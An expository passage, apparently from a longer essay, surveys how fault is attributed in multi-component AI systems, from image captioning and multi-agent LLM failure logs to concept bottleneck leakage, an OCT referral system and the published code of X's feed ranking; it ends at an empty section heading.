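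The captioning system once described a photograph as "A blender sitting on top of a cake", though there was no blender in it. The detector had listed "blender" with a score of only 0.57, indicating some uncertainty. The language model turned the words into an odd sentence, which it ranked only 108th of its 500. The reranker chose that sentence even though it contained a low-scoring word. A better output from any one of the three might have prevented the caption.

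Nushi and colleagues call this entanglement. Because of it, an inspector cannot tell how much each component is to blame from the intermediate outputs of a single run, however readable they are. She has to try repairs separately and together. If repairing either of two components alone hardly helps but repairing both helps a lot, the two are entangled. Over all 1,000 photographs, the gains from the three separate repairs add up to 27.5 points, and the joint repair gained 29.1. Because these totals are so close, entanglement is easier to see in particular captions.

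Correcting a component's output can make the final result worse. Another photograph showed a teddy bear wearing glasses, with a keyboard. The detector correctly listed "teddy", "bear", "wearing", "keyboard" and "glasses", but wrongly added "computer". The caption described a teddy bear sitting on top of a computer, which was close. The corrected list left out "computer" and gave every remaining word the full score of 1.0. The new caption described a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear. The language model had learned from ordinary captions that people, not teddy bears, wear glasses, so when the score for "glasses" rose, it added a person. This weakness hadn't shown with the original list because "glasses" had the lowest score on it.

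This is called non-monotonic error, meaning that improving one part does not always improve the whole. Correcting only the objects in the word lists raised the share of satisfactory captions to 69.1%, but correcting the activities as well lowered it to 68.0%. Correcting only the activities left it at 57.1%, slightly below the unrepaired system. These declines are too small to prove much, but the mechanism is visible in individual captions, where the language model sometimes forced a corrected verb into a sentence such as "A woman holding an office".

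Even with all three components repaired, 13.1% of the captions remained unsatisfactory. One photograph showed a guitar, but the detector's vocabulary didn't include that word. In another, the detector had correctly listed a horse, but the scene was so unusual that the language model wrote no sentence describing it. The workers could correct each component's output but not the way the designers had divided the work among the components. A language model with access to the photograph might have described the horse.

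### Why component accuracies do not multiply

People often estimate the reliability of a pipeline by multiplying the accuracies of its components. If each of three components is right 95% of the time, the estimate is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.857.

This is correct only if the system succeeds exactly when all three components are right, and if their mistakes are independent. Mistakes are seldom independent, because a dark or cluttered photograph is hard for every component that looks at it. If all three components failed on the same 5% of inputs, the chance that all are right would be 95%. If their failures never coincided, it would be 85%. The general formula is

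P(all right) = P(A right) × P(B right, given A right) × P(C right, given A and B right),

and the accuracies that developers report for B and C usually come from separate test sets, which do not contain the last two quantities.

The true figure can also be higher than 95% if later components make up for earlier mistakes, or lower than 85% if a component does well on its own test set but badly on the inputs it gets from the previous component.

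The captioning system shows how far off the product can be. The detector's precision for objects was 0.44, so fewer than half of the objects it listed belonged there, judging by the workers' corrected lists. A product that includes 0.44 cannot exceed 0.44, however good the other components are, yet 57.8% of the captions were satisfactory. Many of the detector's mistakes did no harm because the language model does not have to use every word on the list, and the reranker can pass over captions that do not match the photograph. Also, "right" has no exact meaning for a caption that people rate from 1 to 5.

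### Blame in teams of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that works through a task in steps and can use tools such as a web browser. In a multi-agent system, several agents do different jobs, such as planning, searching the web and reading files, and send one another messages. People can read these intermediate outputs because they are in ordinary language. But agents return to earlier work, and a single run can take more than a hundred steps, so correcting every output and rerunning the rest is no longer practical. Researchers instead try to find the fault by reading the log, a task they call failure attribution.

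Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failed runs from 127 such teams in a dataset named Who&When. An algorithm had assembled 126 of the teams, and people had designed the other, Magentic-One, which has five agents. For each failure the researchers wanted to know which agent was responsible and at which step it made the decisive error. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. The decisive step is then

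t* = the earliest t for which Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ with step t corrected) = 0,

assuming that the agents act correctly after the corrected step. This is the idea behind the captioning experiment, applied to single steps. The difference is that the annotators judged from the logs what a correction would have achieved.

Identifying the mistake that caused each failure was slow and uncertain. The three annotators, all experts on AI agents, spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure. To judge whether an agent had overlooked something on the web, they had to visit the pages it had visited. Each annotator reported being unsure of between 15% and 30% of their labels. When they compared the uncertain cases, they disagreed about some and had to settle them by discussion. Often several agents had made mistakes in the same run, and the annotators had to decide which mistake was serious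 enough to have caused the failure.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the task to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time and stopped at the first one it considered wrong, or repeatedly chose the half of the log it thought contained the error. Reading the whole log was best for naming the agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Reading step by step was best for naming the exact step, with 14.2%. Random guessing would name the right agent in about 21% of cases and the right step in about 12%, so GPT-4o was much better than chance at identifying the agent but only slightly better at identifying the step.

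The step was hardest to find in long logs, and all three procedures had an accuracy near zero in logs with more than 90 steps. They did better when the question was less exact. GPT-4o, when given the whole log, came within five steps of the decisive error in 43.1% of the Magentic-One failures. All three procedures also correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible across the whole set of Magentic-One failures. Their judgements can therefore help a designer decide which agent to improve, even though they are too unreliable to explain a particular failure.

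### What full traces add

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that the logs were part of the problem. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. If an agent states a false figure, it may have misread a correct source or repeated another agent's error, and its output looks the same either way. Chen and colleagues judged that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When cannot be reliably attributed from the outputs alone.

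Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, published in April 2026, contains 220 failures from three systems. Each failure comes with a working copy of the system and a full trace, including everything each component received. In their main procedure, a language model searches the trace for relevant information before identifying the cause of the failure. In another, the model can also rerun the system from a suspected step to check whether changing that step would have affected the outcome.

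| Evidence | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, random guessing | 21% | 12% |
| Who&When, best procedure for each question | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| TraceElephant, outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| TraceElephant, full traces | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant, full traces and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The two benchmarks use different runs, so the fairest comparison is between the rows for TraceElephant. Full traces increased accuracy in identifying the exact step by about three quarters and the agent by about a fifth. Reruns added only three points for the step, or about seven more of the 220 failures. In these tests, the judge knew the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, the judge is closer to the position of someone investigating a live system, and its accuracy with full traces fell to 59.1% for the agent and 26.1% for the step.

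Even with access to everything, the judge missed the decisive step in two thirds of the failures. Mistakes early in a run were the hardest to find. In Magentic-One, the judge found 52% of the decisive steps in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third, probably because a bad plan looks reasonable until the work based on it fails. Human experts had difficulty too. Their first, independent labels had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

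Some of this disagreement is about what makes an agent responsible for a failure. Suppose one agent invents a fact, and two steps later another agent, whose job is to verify facts, lets it through. Who&When defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run, which here is the invention. Chen and colleagues place the error at the earliest point where failure becomes inevitable. The run could still recover until the verifier missed the invented fact, so they blame the verifier. Both definitions are reasonable, but auditors using different ones could read the same trace with equal care and blame different agents, or different companies if each agent has its own supplier.

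Later work has reduced the amount of text used more than it has improved accuracy. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) start from the final result and follow the handovers backwards, so that the judge reads only the steps that contributed to it. They tested this with two language models on Who&When and on LongRCA, a newer collection of 1,140 failures with an average of 156 steps. Their method found the exact step only 1.84% to 3.26% more often than the best of ten earlier methods, but it used 66% to 90% less text than those methods.

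A good score on such a benchmark also may not reflect any understanding of the failure. Researchers can be sure of a failure's cause if they plant it. *ReCast* (2026) reports that Who&When Pro, a successor to the first dataset, contains 12,326 failures, each made by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping it only if the run then failed. But a program may recognise a planted error without tracing how it caused the failure. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that on one benchmark, AFTraj, a simple classifier that reads a single turn at a time did as well as GPT-4.1. The classifier never sees how one step leads to another, so it can hardly be tracing causes. It did better than GPT-4.1 on planted errors and worse on natural failures, so how the two ranked overall depended on how many of each the benchmark contained.

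*ReplayRCA* (2026) avoids labels and returns to the approach of the captioning study. It credits a diagnosis if the run succeeds after someone acts on it. The paper acknowledges that a repair can work without being made where the trouble began. This hardly matters to a designer who wants a working system, but it matters more to an investigator who has to determine which supplier is liable.

### Fault scores without an answer key

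All these methods require knowing that a run has failed, and most require people to rate results or label causes. Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026) try to avoid both requirements in *SETA*. Their method alters the input in a way that should not matter, runs the system again and records which components' outputs change. It looks for patterns over many runs rather than explaining a single failure.

Their main example is a vision system for a railway maintenance vehicle. An object detector looks for signs, signals and obstacles, and when it finds a speed sign, for instance, it calls a classifier to read the limit. The researchers added fog, snow, blur or noise to images of railway lines. Fog may hide an object, so the detector may lose some detections, but it should not report new objects, move the remaining boxes or change their labels. A classifier should return the same label as before. A component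 that breaks any of its rules has deviated, and the whole run counts as a failure if any component deviates.

The score for component i is then the share of failed runs in which it deviated, and the scores are scaled so that they add up to 1:

FC_i = (failed runs in which i deviated) / (all failed runs), and α_i = FC_i / (FC₁ + FC₂ + …).

Suppose the detector deviated in 80 of 100 failed runs and a classifier deviated in 40. Their FC scores are 0.8 and 0.4, so the detector receives two thirds of the blame and the classifier one third.

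In the railway system, the detector had the highest score for all ten kinds of image damage that Chowdhury and D’Souza list. With fog, it scored 0.45, compared with 0.30 for the speed-sign classifier and 0.10 for the main-signal classifier. These scores are hard to interpret and at best give a ranking. Under the formula, they should add up to 1 for each kind of damage, but they add up to 0.25 for one kind of noise and 1.05 for changes in brightness. In a separate check on three image classifiers, the method estimated each one's accuracy to within two percentage points. It picked the wrong one as the weakest, though the bottom two were almost tied.

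The method needs no answer key, but this is also its main limitation. A detector that misses the same signal in clear weather and in fog passes because its output is consistent. Because the method counts any deviation as a system failure, its scores cannot distinguish a mistake that a later component compensated for from one that reached the output. And if fog shifts the detector's box so that the classifier misreads the sign, the method counts both components as faulty, although the classifier might have read a well-placed box correctly. For this reason, Chowdhury and D’Souza describe their scores as correlational. A high score is a good reason to examine a component, and an intervention like that of Nushi and colleagues can then establish how much that component contributes.

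### An added auditor that repeats what it reads

When the agents in a chain belong to different companies, an investigator may have only the reports that each agent filed, without a full trace or a copy of the system to rerun. She could use another language model as an auditor to read the reports and identify the source of the problem. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) tested whether such an auditor checks the agents' claims or merely relays them.

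The experiment simulated a supply chain with six agents, each acting for one link: certification of raw materials, manufacture, inspection, freight, a distribution centre and a shop. Arslan planted a defect at one of the first five links, either a quantity that contradicted earlier figures or a missing record. Each agent reported whether it had noticed a problem, the kind of problem, the evidence for it, and the link where it suspected the problem had begun. An auditor had to name the link where the defect had entered; random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The auditor was always a different model from the agents, and in the main test it was a mid-sized Qwen model.

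When the agents were GPT-4.1 Mini, none of them named the right link in 59.5% of the runs that Arslan analysed this way. The auditor found it in only 4.1% of those runs when it read the reports, far below chance, but in 60.3% when it read the original documents. It could find the defect but followed the agents instead. In 95% of all runs, it chose a link that at least one agent had suggested.

To find out which part of the reports was responsible, Arslan deleted from each one the clause that named the suspected link and left the observations unchanged.

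| Agents' model | Had any agent named the right link? | Auditor's accuracy with the clause | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | No | 4.1% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Yes | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 8.7% | 35.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 80.6% | 71.6% |

So the clause does harm when the agents are wrong and helps when they are right. If the agents are wrong with probability p, the average gain from deleting it is

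p × (gain when they are wrong) − (1 − p) × (loss when they are right).

With the figures in the table, deletion should raise the auditor's overall accuracy if the agents are wrong in more than about a quarter of runs. The Claude agents were wrong in about 27%, close to that threshold, and accuracy barely rose, from 63.2% to 63.5%. For the GPT agents it rose from 26.0% to 35.5%, a clear improvement, but only about half the gain the formula gives. An operator can estimate p in advance by planting defects in test runs, if the agents behave similarly in real use.

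Arslan also ran the chain without any defect. In 7,996 runs in which every agent reported no problem, the auditor accused nobody. But when an agent raised a false alarm, the auditor blamed an innocent link in 34.4% of runs with the GPT agents and 62.6% with the Claude agents. It rejected some false alarms, so it did not simply repeat the agents' reports, but a company accused by mistake could not have relied on it to catch the error.

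Stronger auditors had the same weakness to varying degrees. Arslan repeated the test with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on smaller samples. When the agents were wrong and the clause was present, these models found the right link in 5.0% to 46.0% of runs, depending on the auditor and the agents. Deleting the clause raised each of these rates by 8.5 to 39.0 percentage points. In a second simulated setting, a software delivery chain with a different supplier at each step, deletion helped even more when the agents were wrong and did no clear harm when they were right.

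Both of the experiment's settings are artificial, and the deletion test was an afterthought. Arslan had set out to test whether agents report fewer problems when they share responsibility, which the data did not support. However, Arslan fixed the plans for the stronger auditors and the software chain before collecting data on them. The result resembles what happened to the human expert who read machine-written feature labels before the evidence and later reversed several judgements. Arslan proposes keeping observations and conclusions in separate fields rather than always deleting the conclusions, so that an operator can withhold them from the auditor and still show them to people who need to act on them.

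## An eye-scan system with a readable step in the middle

Workers could correct the captioning system's word lists, but the lists never contained everything that determined the caption, because the reranker also used the photograph. Engineers can instead make all the information that determines the output pass through a readable step. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes such a system for eye scans, which the AI company DeepMind developed with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London.

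Optical coherence tomography (OCT) uses reflected near-infrared light to make a three-dimensional image of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Clinicians use these scans to decide how soon a patient needs to see a specialist. The system's first network gives every point in the scan one of 15 labels, which cover healthy tissues, signs of disease and image faults. The resulting tissue map is a coloured picture that a clinician can compare with the scan. The second network receives only this map. It recommends an urgent, semi-urgent or routine referral, or observation only, and estimates the probability of several diseases.

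The first network learned from 877 scans on which eye doctors had coloured in the tissues by hand, though only on about three of each scan's 128 slices. The second learned from the first network's maps of 14,884 scans from 7,621 patients, along with the patients' diagnoses and referral decisions. The researchers trained five copies of each network. The five tissue maps agree where a scan is clear and differ where it could show more than one tissue, so a clinician can see where the system is unsure.

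De Fauw and colleagues tested the system on 997 new patients and used later medical records to establish the right referral for each. The system was wrong for 5.5% of them. Four retina specialists and four optometrists judged the same scans. The best two had error rates of 6.7% and 6.8%, not significantly higher than the system's, while the other six made significantly more mistakes. When the experts also had the patients' notes and a photograph of the retina, five of the eight came close to the system's performance. The system never recommended only observation for a patient who needed an urgent referral.

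The researchers also trained a single network to go straight from the scan to the referral. Its error rate was 5.5% too, so the readable step did not measurably reduce accuracy. De Fauw and colleagues suggest that a clinician could reject a recommendation when the map is obviously wrong, but the experts in the study worked without the maps, so the study did not measure how often clinicians would notice such errors.

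### A new scanner

The training scans all came from one type of scanner, made by Topcon. When the researchers tried the system on 116 patients with scans from a different type, the Heidelberg Spectralis, 46.6% of its recommendations were wrong. The problem was visible in the maps, where the first network had labelled unfamiliar-looking structures as extra layers of the retina. The network's five copies also drew very different maps of the same eye.

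Eye doctors then coloured in 527 slices from 152 Spectralis scans. The researchers gave the first network separate input layers for each type of scanner and retrained it on scans from both, but left the second network unchanged. The error rate fell to 3.4%, or 4 wrong recommendations in 116. Five retina specialists, who also had the patients' notes, each made two to four mistakes on the same patients.

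The second network was unchanged, so better maps alone removed about 50 of the 54 errors. This is good evidence that nearly all of them had come from the first network. The reasoning is the same as when crowd workers corrected one component of the captioning system by hand, except that here a retrained component supplied the corrections. The repair also took relatively little work, because it required coloured slices but no new diagnoses or referral decisions. It does need enough coloured slices, though. With a third type of scanner, six coloured scans reduced the error rate only from 16.4% to 9.8% in a small trial on 61 scans.

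This fault was fairly easy to find because the researchers knew that the scanner had changed, and the damage appeared in the map, the one place where a person can look. If the map were right and the recommendation wrong, a clinician could conclude that the fault was in the second network, but that is a deep network with no readable step of its own. The map also allows only one label per point, and De Fauw and colleagues acknowledge that it may not suit diagnoses that depend on information outside those labels. In such cases, a clinician who checked the map would find nothing wrong with it.

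### Concept bottleneck models

The same design works with a list of named properties instead of a map. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, cite the eye-scan system as an example of a general type, which they write as

y = f(g(x)).

The function g takes an input x and predicts a list of concepts that people chose in advance. The function f takes only those predictions and produces the answer y. In one task, x is an X-ray of a knee, the ten concepts include bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and y is the severity of arthritis.

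Suppose, with invented numbers, that f uses two concepts:

severity = 1 × (narrowed joint space) + 2 × (bone spur),

and that the model calls a case severe if the total is above 2. For one patient g gives 0.6 for the narrowed joint space and 0.9 for a bone spur, so the total is 0.6 + 1.8 = 2.4 and the model predicts severe arthritis. A radiologist sees that the supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image and changes its score to 0. The total falls to 0.6, and the case is no longer severe. She has corrected the answer and also learned what it depended on, since the model would not have called the case severe without the bone spur. This is a fact about the model, as Koh and colleagues stress, and not about what causes arthritis.

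Other models predict concepts alongside the answer instead of computing the answer from them. Their list of concepts can look the same, but changing it has no effect on the answer. An auditor therefore has to know whether the answer is computed from the concepts before she relies on the list.

Koh and colleagues trained the two functions in three ways. In independent training, f learns from the true concepts that people have recorded. In sequential training, which the eye-scan system also used, g learns first and f then learns from g's predictions. In joint training, both learn together and the computer minimises

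total loss = error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts,

where λ sets how much the concepts matter.

On knee X-rays, all three versions were about as accurate as an ordinary network. A harder task was to identify 200 bird species in photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour as the concepts. The ordinary network was wrong 17.5% of the time, compared with 19.9% for joint training and about 24% for independent and sequential training. Koh and colleagues note that joint training can modify the concepts to improve the answer. As a result, a concept's score may come to represent more than its name suggests.

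### How scores leak

Researchers call this leakage. Suppose a bird model has the concept "black wings" and has to tell crows from blackbirds, both of which have black wings. The true value is 1 for both species, so it can't separate them. But g produces graded scores, and joint training may lead it to give crows 0.95 and blackbirds 0.70. Anyone who reads scores above 0.5 as "yes" will find the concept right every time, while f uses the difference to name the species. With a small λ, the slightly higher concept error adds little to the training loss. Koh and colleagues used a λ of 0.01 for the birds.

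A user looks at a blackbird, sees that its wings are definitely black, and raises the score from 0.70 to 1. Her correction is true, but it overwrites the hidden signal, so the model changes its answer from the right one to "crow".

Mutual information, written I(A; B), measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let C be the true value of a concept, Ĉ the model's score for it and Y the right answer. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines task leakage as

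I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y).

If crows and blackbirds are equally common, the true value of "black wings" provides 0 bits of information about which of the two a bird is, while the leaky score provides 1 bit, which is enough to tell them apart. In inter-concept leakage, the score for one concept carries extra information about another. For example, the score for "black wings" might also reveal the shape of the beak.

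Graded scores can leak information about species even without joint training. In sequential training, g is trained without species labels, but its scores still vary with details of the photograph, and f can learn to use that variation. In independent training, f learns only from the true zeros and ones, so it never learns to use the difference between 0.70 and 0.95.

There was early evidence that good concept scores do not guarantee that the concepts have their intended meaning. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) traced predictions back to parts of the input and found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. In a toy problem from *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), the answer is "yes" if either of two concepts is present. Leakage appears there as extra structure in the distribution of a concept's scores,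 which an inspector who sees only one case at a time would miss.

### Measuring leakage and removing it

To measure leakage, researchers can choose a property that is not on the concept list and test whether the model's scores reveal it anyway. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, train one small classifier to guess the property N from the true concepts C, and another to guess it from C together with the model's internal concept values Z. Their measure is

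leakage = (uncertainty about N given C − uncertainty about N given C and Z) / total uncertainty about N.

A result of 0% means that the model's values reveal nothing more about N than the true concepts do.

Their remedy adds a penalty to joint training that pulls the internal value for a concept towards one fixed number when the concept is present and towards another when it is absent. Crows and blackbirds would then get nearly the same value for "black wings". The researchers tested weak, medium and strong penalties on several tasks. In one, the model names the shape of an object in a simple artificial scene, using concepts for other properties that give little information about shape. Another uses the bird photographs with only some of the attributes.

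| Model | Leakage, shapes | Correct answers, shapes | Leakage, birds | Correct answers, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 45.5% | 100.0% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 18.1% | 100.0% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| With weak penalty | 2.5% | 100.0% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| With medium penalty | 0.2% | 32.2% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
| With strong penalty | 0.0% | 30.1% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

The standard concept bottleneck classified every shape correctly using concepts that barely help to identify shapes, so it must have encoded the shape in scores labelled as something else. When the strong penalty prevented this, accuracy fell to 30.1%, a fair indication of how little the named concepts contribute. On the bird photographs, the strong penalty lowered accuracy by about four percentage points and removed only part of the measured leakage.

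The row for the weak penalty also shows a limit of the leakage measure. Leakage is only 2.5%, yet the model still identifies every shape. In this task, Almudévar and colleagues tested only for the colours of the floor and walls, and a model can stop leaking those and still leak the shape. A low figure therefore applies only to the properties the auditor tested.

An older remedy is to round scores to 0 or 1 before f receives them. Almudévar and colleagues compared their method with a rounding model that also accounts for how concepts occur together. The rounding model classified 75.5% of the birds correctly, about two percentage points fewer than the standard concept bottleneck, and only 29.7% of the shapes. Rounding would remove the difference between 0.95 and 0.70 in the crow example, but it would also discard the model's uncertainty about a concept.

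A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports how much more information a predicted concept carries about the answer than its true value does. In one training run per design, the score was 0.0523 for a standard concept bottleneck and 0.0017 for an energy-based model, which scores how well concepts and answers fit together. The energy-based model's score was low because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. Almudévar and colleagues looked at internal values and found that, in the shape task, this type of model kept even more unlisted information than an ordinary network.

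### Leaving some leakage in

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that removing all leakage is a mistake because concept lists are usually incomplete. If a list omits scales, for example, a model can't use it to identify reptiles reliably. With only 22 concepts for the 200 bird species, an independently trained model with little leakage was right 47.6% of the time. A model with the same 22 concepts plus 500 unnamed values reached 73.3% and predicted the concepts about as accurately.

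The unnamed values are a side channel that correcting a concept does not overwrite, and f may learn to rely on them and ignore the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore adds a loss that measures the error in the answer after all the concepts have been set to their true values. With this loss, the leaky model improved as users corrected more concepts. On average, 4.3 of its five most heavily weighted inputs for each species were also among the non-leaky model's top five, compared with 2.0 without the loss.

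The overlap shows that the two models gave the most weight to nearly the same concepts, but not that the concepts account for the leaky model's answers. About 26 percentage points of its accuracy depend on values that nobody can read. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a non-leaky model can't fully explain its predictions with an incomplete list either. But the non-leaky model's list, though a poor description of the bird, gives an auditor a nearly complete account of what f used, even when the answer is wrong. With the leaky model, she can't tell whether a particular answer came from the concepts or the side channel. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) accepts that task leakage can be useful if it is well controlled, but holds that leakage between concepts is always undesirable.

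Another difficulty is that users seldom correct every concept. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, a paper that Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, study what happens when they correct only some. Let R(S) be the model's average loss after someone corrects the set of concepts S. The harm is

η(S) = R(S) − R(no corrections),

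so a positive value means that true corrections have made the model worse. They prove that this harm can be arbitrarily large even when a model comes as close as one likes to Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions for harmless leakage. These are that the side channel holds the information missing from the concepts, and that the information about each concept stays in the part that a correction changes.

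In their experiment, models named birds with the help of 50 concepts, and the researchers applied true corrections one at a time in 512 random orders. Models trained with Espinosa Zarlenga's loss were slightly better after all 50 corrections than before any. But in 91.2% of the orders, they were at some point worse than with no corrections. Similarly, the captioning system produced a worse caption from a corrected word list.

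Verghese and colleagues then added a penalty for every training step in which one more true correction increases the loss. The share of orders with a point at which corrections do harm fell to 51.4%, and the average size of the worst harm fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy hardly changed, at 78.1% instead of 78.2%. The concept predictions were a little less accurate than in a model trained without either loss. These figures are averages over many photographs, so a user who corrects one case could still see a larger harm.

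### Single large models in medicine

Since 2018, a different approach has become common in medical imaging, in which developers train one large network on many images and then adapt it to a particular task with a smaller labelled set. In *Fine Tuning RETFound with Clinically Guided Foveal ROI for Automated DRIL Classification*, Chakrapani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) adapt RETFound, a large model for retinal images, to recognise disorganised inner layers of the retina in OCT scans, which help doctors judge the extent of swelling caused by diabetes.

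The tie at 5.5% in the study by De Fauw and colleagues doesn't show whether this approach or a two-part system is better, because both of their designs learned referrals from the same 14,884 scans and neither had such broad pretraining. The bird experiments suggest that the accuracy lost by adding a readable step depends mostly on how much of the relevant information the step can hold. A detailed tissue map may hold nearly all the information needed for a referral, while a short list of concepts for a less well understood disease could leave out a great deal.

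The tissue map had two practical advantages in 2018. Developers could adapt the system to a new scanner with few new labels, and clinicians could check everything that the second network received. The first advantage matters less with pretraining, since a pretrained model may also need few new labels, but pretraining alone does not give clinicians an intermediate step to check. Developers could combine the two approaches by using a large pretrained model to produce the tissue map that a second network takes as input.

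## The published code of X's feed ranking

People who want to know why X shows them one post rather than another have to rely on what the company publishes, whereas De Fauw and colleagues could examine every part of the eye-scan system they had built. X is the only major social network that has released elements of its recommendation code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). X first released code in March 2023, when its owner, Elon Musk, promised that anyone would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". It released revised versions in July 2023 and September 2025.

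Bekavac and Mayer examined the September 2025 version to see how much of the system an outsider can audit from it. They had little earlier work to build on. In a review they cite, only one of 176 algorithm audits involved reading source code, and it concerned news apps.

### Walking back from the timeline

The release has about 615,000 lines of code, which belong to dozens of services that exchange data. Many of the values that shape a user's feed are not in it at all. Bekavac and Mayer therefore did not read it from beginning to end. They started with the finished timeline and followed each decision back to the components and data behind it, a procedure they call a backwards walk:

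1. From X's help pages and its staff's public posts, list the components that X describes as running or recently changed. These statements only determine where to look and do not count as evidence.
2. Find the code that assembles the timeline and follow its connections to each listed component.
3. Check that a pipeline which serves the feed leads to the component, and set the component aside if none does.
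4. Trace every signal the component uses back towards its origin, until the trail either ends inside the release or leaves it.
5. Classify the component, and record each missing part as a dead-end.

The 2025 update was a single change that added 65,319 lines and removed 3,195, so comparing it with the previous version showed what was new. Bekavac and Mayer used Claude models to help find definitions and references, but checked every claim about the code themselves against one archived version.

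Their four classes describe how much an auditor can learn about a component:

| Class | What she can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I, fully inspectable | The logic and its values | The formula that puts an account's reputation on a scale from 0 to 100 |
| II, parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values X uses | The reduction for posts from accounts the viewer does not follow |
| III, interface only | The call to a component and the signals that come back | The attachment of labels by Grok, X's own large language model |
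| IV, opaque | A name | The internal table of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into the feed |

Even a fully inspectable component may have inputs that nobody outside can see. The reputation formula is

reputation = 130 + 5.21 × ln(r),

rounded and kept between 0 and 100, where r measures an account's standing in the network of who follows whom. If r is 0.001, the result is 94, before a penalty for accounts that follow many more people than follow them. Anyone can check this calculation. X has not released the data from which r comes, however, so an outsider cannot check the score of any actual account.

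### A reply from a paying user

X sells its blue checkmark as part of a subscription. Bekavac and Mayer trace how the system decides whether to show a subscriber's reply to someone who does not follow her. The reply competes with some 1,700 other candidates.

| Step | What happens to the reply | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | A service retrieves it from one of about 35 sources of posts by accounts the viewer does not follow | Parameter-dependent, and interface only where a source uses an external index |
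| Early filters | They remove it if it is more than 48 hours old, a duplicate or something the viewer has already seen | Fully inspectable |
| Added information | Other services supply the author's paid status, a score for how well the post matches the viewer's interests and, if a switch is on, Grok's labels | Interface only |
| Scoring | A model called Navi predicts 15 kinds of response; the system adds them up with weights and applies two reductions | Interface only for Navi, parameter-dependent for the weights and reductions |
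| Late filters | If their switches are on, they remove it when Grok has labelled it as gore, adult content, spam or violent | Parameter-dependent, with interface-only labels as inputs |
| Mixing | The system combines the ranked posts with advertisements and other modules at fixed positions | Fully inspectable, except for an opaque video carousel |

The two reductions apply because the viewer does not follow the author and because the post is a reply. Each multiplies the score by 0.75 by default:

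final score = base score × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 × base score.

Suppose the reply competes for a place with a post whose final score is 0.50 (all scores here are invented). With a base score of 0.80, the reply ends up at 0.45 after the reductions and loses, but with a base score of 0.95 it ends up at 0.53 and wins. The same cut in score can therefore have different effects on how many people see a post. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* makes the same point about the 2023 release, which doubled or quadrupled the scores of paying users' posts. The audience for those posts could have grown by a factor of less than two or more than four.

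Outsiders also do not know whether the reductions are 0.75 in practice, because 0.75 is only the default. X can set different values for different groups of users while the system runs.

### Thirteen missing parts

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead-ends, points where running code depends on something X has not released. For six of them, including two ranking models and the system that produces Grok's labels, only the interface is visible. Four are opaque: the definitions of those labels, the table of evergreen posts, the origin of the verification badges other than the blue one, and the video product behind the carousel. For the other three, the logic is visible, but X has withheld the settings for the reputation calculation, the switches that turn whole components on or off, and the 30 weights that combine predictions into a score.

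All 30 weights have a default of 0.0. With these values the sum would be

score = 0 × p₁ + 0 × p₂ + … = 0

for every post, whatever the model predicted, and the feed would have no order. X must therefore load other values when the system runs.

The code does limit those values. The weight for the chance that a user reports the post must lie between −20,000 and 0, two other weights between −1,000 and 0, and five weights for time spent on a post between 0 and 1,000. The other 22 weights can be anything from −10,000 to 10,000. An auditor can be sure that X does not reward a post for being likely to attract reports, but cannot tell from the code whether most of the other responses count for or against a post. Outsiders knew a little more about the 2023 system because a document in a companion repository gave weights under which a reply counted 27 times as much as a like.

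Bekavac and Mayer conclude that the components that determine which posts appear, and in what order, are either interface-only or opaque. This is true of the ranking models and Grok's labels, but their inventory lists the weights as parameter-dependent. X could disclose the weights by publishing 30 numbers, whereas a ranking model would take far more work to disclose and to understand.

In March 2023, the code by default multiplied the score of a subscriber with a paid checkmark by 4 for viewers who followed her and by 2 for everyone else. The 2025 version doesn't have these multipliers, but paid status is still one of Navi's inputs and may raise or lower her score. Nobody outside X can see by how much, or tell whether the advantage has shrunk, grown or disappeared.

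### Code that no longer runs

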